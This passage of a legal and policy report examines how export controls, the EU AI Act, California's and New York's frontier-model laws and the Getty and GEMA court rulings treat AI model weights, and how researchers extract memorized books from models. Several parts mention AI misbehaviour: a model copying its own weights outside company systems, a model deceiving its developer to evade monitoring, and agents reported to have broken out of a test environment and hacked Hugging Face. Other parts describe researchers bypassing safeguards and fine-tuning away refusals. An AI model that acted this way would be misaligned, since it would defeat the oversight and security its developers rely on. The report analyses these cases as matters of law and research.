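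Readability alone does not settle the question, though. A music file is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, yet the First Amendment protects recorded music because a machine can turn the numbers into something people hear. A machine can likewise turn weights into text, but a musician decides what a recording will contain, while a developer decides only in a general way what a model will write. The answer probably depends mainly on how much this difference matters. A court that sees a model as its developer's work, shaped by choices about data and training, will be more willing to protect the weights than one that sees it as a tool for producing text on request.

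Even if weights are speech, *Junger* would leave the government considerable room to restrict their publication. A limit based on computation does not depend on any opinion the model expresses, and preventing cyberattacks is a substantial interest. The government would have more trouble showing that the restriction works. If an equally capable foreign model is already online, banning publication of the American one would do little to reduce the danger. The case for a ban is much stronger if the American model is well ahead.

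Requiring a license to publish weights could also raise a procedural problem. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, and the Ninth Circuit objected to much the same feature in *Bernstein*. A license requirement with a presumption of denial and no ordinary appeal would resemble the system that court rejected.

ECCN 4E091 largely avoided these questions because it did not restrict publication. A company sending a secret file to its own data center abroad would have found it hard to present the transfer as speech, since it was not telling the public anything. Excluding publication therefore made the rule easier to defend in court, though it also left the most dangerous route open.

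### Announced in May 2025, removed in November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told staff not to enforce it.

Lawyers disagreed about what had happened to the entry for weights. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised that ECCN 4E091 "has effectively been removed". But agencies normally need a new regulation to repeal an old one, and Commerce had issued only a press release. Commerce also described the rescission inconsistently, as "announced" on the web page and "initiated" in the PDF.

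Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into the matter. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on May 12, that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had explained that the text would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was complete. GAO also found that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

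The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule even though nobody was enforcing it, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. A company could argue that it had relied on the press release, but Pillsbury did not treat that argument as sufficient.

BIS had tried to replace the rule earlier that year. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26 and withdrew it on March 13. In June, while the entry for weights was still on the control list, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models through a directive to the company.

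The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. The new rule confirms that BIS never enforced the old one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept a few provisions on chips but deleted ECCN 4E091. The entry had been on the control list for 22 months, and no exporter had faced a penalty under it.

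## 2024 to 2026: safety laws that name weights as something to secure

To control weights, BIS had to put them in a class meant for blueprints and formulas. Legislators in the EU, California and New York wrote new laws for AI models, so they could name weights directly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. New York uses the same definition. Under these laws, nobody has to decide whether the file is software, technology or a record, but it is still difficult to decide which models the laws should cover and what developers must do with the weights.

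### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, and the weights and architecture behind it are a model. The Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring apply to systems, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Separate rules for models matter because a model may be able to write code for cyberattacks before anyone has built a product with it.

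Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

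Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight and token, that gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the European threshold. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, so the same file is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a "frontier model" in either state.

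A provider that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license does not have to prepare the two sets of documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. If the model poses systemic risk, all of these duties apply. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, publishing weights would have ended export control over them, whereas in Europe it only reduces the paperwork for models without systemic risk.

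### Security before release

The Act requires adequate security but leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it. Signing can help a company show that it complies, but companies can also show this in other ways.

The code's security measures are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. For unreleased weights, a company that signs commits to:

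- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, with alerts if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, in memory that does not keep them afterwards;
- restrict physical access to data centers, and check at least every six months which people and programs can reach the weights;
- limit how fast data can leave through any interface with access to the weights.

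A speed limit on copying helps because weights are large and a thief would have to go unnoticed for the whole transfer. Copying the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 39 hours at one megabyte per second, but 162 days at ten kilobytes per second.

At a minimum, these measures have to stop a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company has to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if it expects such an attacker. It must also plan for insiders, including the model, which might copy its weights outside the company's systems. A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

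The security commitment ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it does not cover models less capable than one anyone can download.

California and New York require much less. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. Neither state sets a security standard, and the developer can redact details that would help an attacker. A company with less revenue does not need a framework, even if its model is just as capable.

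### When a theft is a reportable incident

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
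- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same list. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

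The death-or-injury condition makes the rule on weights very weak. If a criminal group copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as unauthorized access. If someone is hurt months later, the developer may never connect the injury to the theft, because it cannot see what the thieves do with their copy.

An earlier version of the bill on the New York State Senate's website was stricter. It covered theft, accidental release and "escape" of the weights whenever the incident clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The European code is also stricter, as these examples show:

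| Event | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report as unauthorized access | No report as unauthorized access |
| The theft results in a death | Report the theft within 5 days and the death within 10 | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| The developer publishes the weights itself | No security incident | No security incident | No security incident |

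California's list had its first serious test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Under the European code, a serious cyberattack by a model must be reported within five days, even if nobody is injured.

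Pho also reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 bill, instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

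### The federal position on open weights

None of these laws prohibits publishing weights as such. The US government considered restricting publication in 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open models at President Biden's request. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that publication adds beyond that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

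NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor open models but not yet restrict them. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to weights. This was sensible given the weak evidence, but it works only if officials act before a developer publishes a dangerous model.

President Trump revoked the order that called for the report in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated publication as the developer's decision and called on the government to encourage open models. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 resembles the monitoring that NTIA recommended, but restricting a Chinese company's release is much harder than measuring what its model can do.

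The administration has also opposed state regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. Illinois still passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

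### What each trigger misses

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold based on training computation covers more models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with it, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption.

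Raising the threshold would not help with fine-tuning, which can change what a model will do at very little cost. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing harmful requests would take

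6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹

operations, or about 500,000 times less.

California and New York count the computing power used for fine-tuning toward a model's total. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards probably does not qualify. The original developer may still have to report what happens with the modified model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, in which she expected that developers might file reports on models modified by unaffiliated third parties. In such a report, the developer could explain the limits of what it knew.

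Merging, which combines the weights of existing models by averaging or a similar method, takes almost no computation. The state laws do not explain how to count a merged model's computation. If two companies each used 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and a third company merges the results, the new model exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if the two totals are added. The earlier New York bill expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended law does not, so it may not cover a distilled model whose own training stays below the threshold.

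A capability assessment could catch all of these models, because it measures what a model can do regardless of how someone made it. The European code requires companies to test their models at least as thoroughly as a likely attacker would and, where relevant, to check whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. But a developer cannot test every version other people will make. A hobbyist who merges two models may never test the result, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model only if it learns that the model exists.

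Whether the weights are public is the easiest trigger to check, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. It also works badly for modified models. If a company privately fine-tunes a published model, the new weights are secret, but an outsider may be able to make something very similar from the public version.

### A dangerous model before and after publication

A developer finds in testing that its new model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, can write working cyberattacks. If the developer has signed the European code, it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before offering the model in the EU. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision to release the model by the time of release, although the office can allow up to 15 extra business days for the full report if the developer submits an interim one.

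The Commission does not have to approve the release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can act on the model's capabilities alone, without finding personal data in the weights or a defect in the training data.

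In California, a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but the law doesn't give any official the power to block the release. If the developer's own framework promised not to release such a model, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking that promise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a leading model. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

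New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model there. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not what the model can do. The earlier bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

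The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk also fits this model poorly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal has the model write an attack but directs the attack himself, the harm may fall outside the definition, however large. The definition does cover expert help with biological or chemical weapons, even when a person remains in charge.

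Once the developer publishes the weights, it no longer has to keep them secret, and its remaining duties are mostly to watch for harm and report it. Under the code, companies are to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and social media, since they cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. The Commission can still order the developer to withdraw the model, but that does not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

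## 2025 and 2026: measuring how much of a book a model contains

The safety laws in the EU, California and New York regulate weights without anyone having to establish what they contain, but a copyright claim against the model itself requires this, because a model is a copy of a novel only if its weights somehow embody the novel. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested individual books and found that both sides in the lawsuits over AI training describe language models too simply. Writers tend to describe the models as giant copying machines, while developers reply that the weights contain only statistical correlations.

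Most earlier studies could not show how much of any one book a model contained, because they reported averages across many books. If researchers can extract 1 percent of the text in a large sample of books, the model may have memorized all of one book in every hundred, or a few pages of each. The first possibility would matter a great deal to the author of the memorized book and very little to the other 99 authors.

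### The probability of a passage

The usual test works like the one on Pythia, but gives the model 50 tokens from a book and checks whether greedy decoding returns the next 50 exactly, so the result is simply yes or no. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated the extraction probability, which is the chance that a model produces exactly those 50 tokens when it samples its output. It is the product

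p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it.

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, p is about 0.6. If each has a probability of 0.9, p is only about 0.005, so the passage would appear about once in 200 tries. One unexpected word also makes a large difference. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.1, the passage appears about once in 16 tries, but it would fail the yes-or-no test if the model preferred another word at that point.

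The researchers got these figures by putting the whole passage through the model once and reading off the probability it gave to each correct token, so there is no need to run the model thousands of times. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but a commercial service may return only the finished text, without these probabilities.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, which corresponds to an average of about 0.87 per token. The chance of seeing such a passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a passage right at the threshold and 1,000 tries, that gives

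1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and it would take about 3,000 tries to be 95 percent sure of seeing it.

The threshold is meant to rule out coincidence, and it does that well, because text the model has not memorized almost never reaches a probability of 0.87 per token for 50 tokens in a row. It isn't meant as a legal standard. A model that needs a thousand prompts to produce three lines of a novel is a poor substitute for buying the book, and Cooper and colleagues accept that copyright law may need a higher bar. In later work, however, they could often get a nearly identical version of such a passage in one try with a deterministic decoding procedure, so a low probability of exact reproduction doesn't always mean that the text is hard to get.

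### 200 books in 14 open-weight models

The 200 books came from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have trained on. Outsiders usually can't tell how a developer cut a book into pieces for training, so Cooper and colleagues started a new test passage every ten characters. They got about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* alone.

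By this test, most of the 14 models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Models in the same family also differed. Several versions of Llama 1, an older Meta model, had all memorized one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* by the study's standard, but the version with 30 billion weights was the most likely to produce it, doing so in about 35 percent of attempts.

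This study also produced the Harry Potter text that Llama 3.1 70B wrote out almost in full. The researchers gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter and used a deterministic procedure. According to Lemley and Cooper, most of the differences from the researchers' reference text were in formatting and spelling. The copy in Books3 was the British edition, but the model used American spelling. Presumably its training data also included the American text, or long quotations from it. If so, leaving out Books3 might not have kept the book out of the weights.

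### Four commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested whether providers' refusals and filters prevent the extraction of books from four commercial models. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a book with an instruction to continue, then kept asking for more. They then compared the output with the book, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text. Two of the models complied right away, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in the other two.

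| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Did the researchers bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure in the table comes from a single run, with settings that the researchers chose separately for each model, so the table is not a reliable ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 percent measures how much of the book it produced, and it may have memorized far more.

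Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and they chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all the text of two of these books, and of two older books no longer in copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent or less of the book.

The researchers notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app, but the method still worked on some of the systems. These percentages may not apply to the newer models that all four companies have since released.

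### Fine-tuning and the 85 to 90 percent figure

A customer who fine-tunes a commercial model can also change how readily it reproduces memorized text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose in an author's style, as a writing assistant might. They gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books excluded from the fine-tuning and generated 100 attempts at each passage. They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books.

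Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, while machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized the books in their original training and that the safeguards only suppressed the text. That would fit the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, where conversational training had hidden memorized passages without removing them.

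The long passages in the study are very good evidence for this conclusion. The longest ran to more than 460 words without a mistake. Given only a summary, the fine-tuned DeepSeek model reproduced more than 400 words of an essay by Joan Didion. The summary did not contain those words, and the model could not have produced them in the right order by chance.

The 85 to 90 percent figure is much weaker, because the score behind it counts very short matches. A word in the book counts as covered if it falls within any run of five or more words that also appears in any of the model's attempts. Many five-word runs, such as "at the end of the", appear in almost any novel. The score also combines matches from all attempts, so a book could score highly even if the model never produced a full page of it in order.

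The summaries may also have supplied some of the matching words. Each was about half as long as the passage it described, named the characters and kept the order of events. Suppose a novel contains the words "Anna and her brother walked to the harbor", and the summary contains "Anna walks with her brother to the harbor". A capable model could write the novel's eight words without having seen the novel. Liu and colleagues discounted any run of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but these two sentences share no run that long, so all eight words would count as memorized.

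One of two checks scored what the models wrote for one book against a different, unrelated book. The average was 11 percent, which gives a rough idea of how many matches come from common phrases. The average for books by authors outside the fine-tuning data was about 49 percent, so common phrases explain only part of the result. But this check cannot show whether the summaries helped the models, because each summary described a different book from the one used for scoring.

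The second check concerns the summaries, and those that shared more words with their passages did not lead to noticeably longer matches. However, the researchers compared the summaries with the longest match for each passage, not with the number of short matches. The check therefore supports their conclusion about the long passages, where it was least in doubt, but provides little evidence about the five-word matches behind the headline figure.

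A better control would repeat the whole procedure on novels published after the models' training data ended. The models could not have memorized those novels, so any score would have to come from common phrases, the summaries or both. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is memorization.

Liu and colleagues also found that largely the same books were easiest to extract from all three models, which they attribute to similar training data. That is plausible, particularly since popular books scored higher. But the summaries given to all three models were made in the same way, so a flaw in them could have shifted the models' scores in the same direction.

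Even if the 85 percent figure is correct, it does not mean that a customer could get 85 percent of a readable book. The matches are scattered among other text, and someone would need the original to pick them out and put them in order. The researchers also needed the original to write the summaries. In copyright cases, it can matter whether a model's output could replace the book in the market. The Harry Potter experiments came much closer to producing such a replacement, because the model wrote the book out from beginning to end.

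### Does extraction show that the weights hold a copy?

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights encode information about the training data but deny that extracting a text proves that the model contains a copy of it.

Haviv and colleagues start from how courts have treated earlier technologies. A PDF of a novel is a copy because ordinary software turns it back into the novel, exactly and every time. An encrypted PDF contains the same information, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy. They think extracting text from a model resembles recovering a deleted file from a hard drive, which takes effort and some knowledge of what was there. For instance, researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by prompting it with other passages from the book.

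They also compare extraction to experiments in which researchers reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The scan must contain information about the picture, but few people would say that the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. The reconstruction software has already learned from many other images what pictures generally look like, and it fills in whatever the scan leaves out.

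These comparisons work best when the researcher supplies a lot. A prompt of 50 tokens for every 50 tokens of output helps a good deal, and a detailed plot summary may help even more. The comparisons work much less well for Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B, because a few opening words, perhaps 60 bytes of text, cannot supply the half a megabyte that follows. Unlike the brain-scan software, the decoding software does not fill in the gaps. It only picks the likeliest token, and would do the same for a cookbook, which makes it quite similar to a PDF reader. "There is nowhere else it could be," Cooper wrote of memorized text in an earlier article with the law professor James Grimmelmann, which Cooper and colleagues quote.

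The developers' phrase "statistical correlations" is accurate even in this case, but the correlations are so specific that they determine nearly every word. Lemley and Cooper discuss the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a "blurry JPEG" of the web, which they think is useful as long as one remembers that some parts of the picture are much sharper than others. A model may have kept only general patterns of language and plot from most books, but it has kept the text of a few.

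Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain a copy. Their example is a simple program that classifies new items by comparing them with stored examples, so that its parameters are the training data. Their disagreement with Lemley and Cooper is therefore partly about what counts as proof, and a text that comes out whole from a trivial prompt should come close to meeting Haviv and colleagues' standard. A passage that appears once in a thousand tries, or only after fine-tuning, is a less clear case. More experiments probably won't settle such cases, because they depend on how easily someone must be able to retrieve a work before the law treats it as copied.

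They are more convincing when they warn against using memorization to measure infringement. A model may have memorized phone numbers or stock phrases that copyright doesn't protect. It can also infringe copyright without repeating a sentence of the original, for example by writing a new story about a protected character, and a test for matching words would miss this. They would therefore rather judge what a model produces than what is in its weights.

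### Particular books in particular models

There is strong evidence that Llama 3.1 70B encodes nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, and that every complete downloaded copy of its weights does too. There is also strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded nearly all of two books that were still in copyright. A judge would have good reason to disbelieve a claim that either model contained only abstract patterns.

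The writer of an obscure novel could use very little from the same studies in court. Her book may be in Books3, and a developer may have trained on it, but most of the books Cooper and colleagues tested left no detectable passages in most of the models. That does not prove that her book left none, because the test required 50 exact tokens and would miss a passage the model had memorized with a few words changed. She would need a measurement of her own book in the model she was suing over. Cooper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for writers to sue as a class, since the results may differ from one member's book to another's.

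These results don't justify general claims about language models. The 200 books are about a thousandth of Books3, and Books3 is a small part of what developers train on. The 14 open-weight models differed a great deal, and newer models have different training data and sizes. Lemley and Cooper warn against generalizing even about a single model, because it may have memorized one book and almost nothing of another.

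The developer of a closed model has better evidence than anyone else. Outsiders see only the output that gets past the safeguards. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it sometimes returned an empty response with a notice that it had stopped because it was reciting. A court that wanted extraction probabilities for such a model would have to order the developer to calculate them or to let an expert do so.

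An authority worried about cyberattacks could not use extraction, because it compares a model's output with a known original, and the ability to break into a network has no original. Evaluators have to give the model tasks and see how far it gets, as the British and American governments did with Kimi K3. Like the researchers who extracted books, they face the problem that a hosted model's refusal is poor evidence of what its weights would allow after fine-tuning.

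## November 2025 to 2026: courts in London and Munich disagree on whether a model is a copy

Extraction experiments can show that a model's weights contain a text, but a judge has to decide whether that makes the weights a copy of it. On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. On November 11, a court in Munich held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine German song lyrics. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two courts had very different evidence.

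### Getty's remaining claim

Getty, which licenses photographs and videos, sued Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, for scraping millions of its pictures to train the model. According to the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped most of this case shortly before closing submissions.

Getty dropped the training claim because UK copyright law covers only copying in the UK, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there. It also dropped its claim over infringing outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. Its database right claim depended on the other two, so Getty dropped that as well. Getty pursued a trade mark claim over generated images that carried its watermark, with what Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's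 *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* calls "very limited success".

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies, such as importing pirated DVDs for sale. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Getty had to show that Stability had imported Stable Diffusion into the UK for more than private and domestic use, or had possessed or distributed it in the course of business. It also had to show that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

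### Whether a download is an article

Stability argued that an article has to be a physical object. If so, nobody could be liable for importing a model that arrives as a download. Getty replied that a news article isn't a physical object either.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith thought the word "article" meant little on its own, so she looked at the rest of the Act. Section 17 defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". She read this definition broadly enough to include cloud storage, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Getty Images v Stability AI Part II*. Parliament can't have had cloud storage in mind in 1988, but English courts generally apply statutes to later technology. Since an electronic file can be a copy, it would make little sense if it could never be an article. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the law firm CMS expects this part of the ruling to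 survive an appeal.

Stability lost on this point. If a model published online does contain a protected work, its distributor cannot avoid liability in the UK by arguing that it never shipped a disk.

### Weights that store no photograph

Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy because of how they were made, without claiming that they contained its pictures. It relied on section 27(3), under which an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". During training, computers stored the images and loaded temporary copies into the memory of the chips that calculated the weights. Getty argued that this would have been an infringement if it had happened in the UK, so it did not matter what the weights contained.

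The judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her conclusion that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. According to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI English High Court Rejects Secondary Copyright Claim*, the decisive factor was the finding that the weights did not store Getty's works and never had.

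The words "never had" matter because of *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which the court held that a memory chip was an infringing copy while it contained copied data, even though that lasted only a fraction of a second. Stable Diffusion's weights did not hold a photograph even that briefly, since the temporary copies were elsewhere in the computers' memory.

Getty's reading has some support in the text, because section 27(3) refers to how an article was made, not what it contains. It would also close a gap that lets developers train a model in a country with looser rules and then sell it in the UK.

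But Getty's reading seems too broad. Suppose an author abroad photocopies a hundred articles without permission and then writes a textbook in her own words. The photocopies infringe copyright, but the textbook contains no sentence from the articles. On Getty's reading, a shop that imported the textbook might still be importing an infringing copy. Getty could answer that processing the images creates the weights, whereas photocopying only prepares an author to write. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the weights a copy of anything. The Act restricts the import of copies, so the judge's reading is more natural.

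Getty wanted roughly the remedy that the FTC obtained against Everalbum, which had to delete its models because of the data it had used to build them. The FTC could write that remedy into a settlement, but Getty had to find a legal basis for it in a 1988 statute.

The ruling leaves open the possibility that some image models contain copies. The weights of the early versions of Stable Diffusion fill 3.44 gigabytes, while one of the datasets used in training takes up about 220 terabytes, or 64,000 times as much. But the experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images. Getty had no evidence that this had happened with any of the photographs it was suing over.

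### Nine songs and a few simple questions

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The Munich Regional Court I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data.

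GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the verses. In some tests they used a customized version with web search switched off and instructions describing it as an expert on song lyrics. ChatGPT's versions differed from the originals, but the songs were clearly recognizable.

OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show how, it gave ChatGPT a riddle in 13 parts whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. One answer was six times six, and another was the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The court thought the riddle supported GEMA, because OpenAI had to supply the lines almost word by word, while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title. The judges also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

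This is good evidence of memorization, because a song title cannot supply two verses and a chorus. The customized instructions said that ChatGPT knew all lyrics, which may have made it more likely to answer, but they contained no lyrics.

The Munich court's standard is looser than the 50 exact tokens that Cooper and colleagues required for books, because the output only had to reproduce the song recognizably. The judges did not need to know how often ChatGPT would do this. The ruling does not help a songwriter whose work ChatGPT cannot reproduce. These nine songs are famous, and their lyrics are probably on many web pages.

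### How a lyric can be in the parameters

A 2001 EU directive gives authors control over reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form". German courts apply this to any physical fixation from which people can perceive the work, directly or with the help of a machine. The Munich judges held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o met this test because training had set the parameters so that the models could reproduce the lyrics, and a user could make the lyrics visible by asking for them.

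OpenAI argued that the models contained no separate record of any song. The Munich court replied that the law does not require one. It compared the weights to a progressive JPEG, an image format that spreads the information about a picture throughout the file. The court also found it irrelevant that the lyrics were present only as probabilities. An MP3 file leaves out much of the original recording but still counts as a copy.

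So the weights can be a copy of a passage even if the passage is very hard to locate in them, and therefore very hard to erase. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid copyright by storing works in a form that nobody could untangle.

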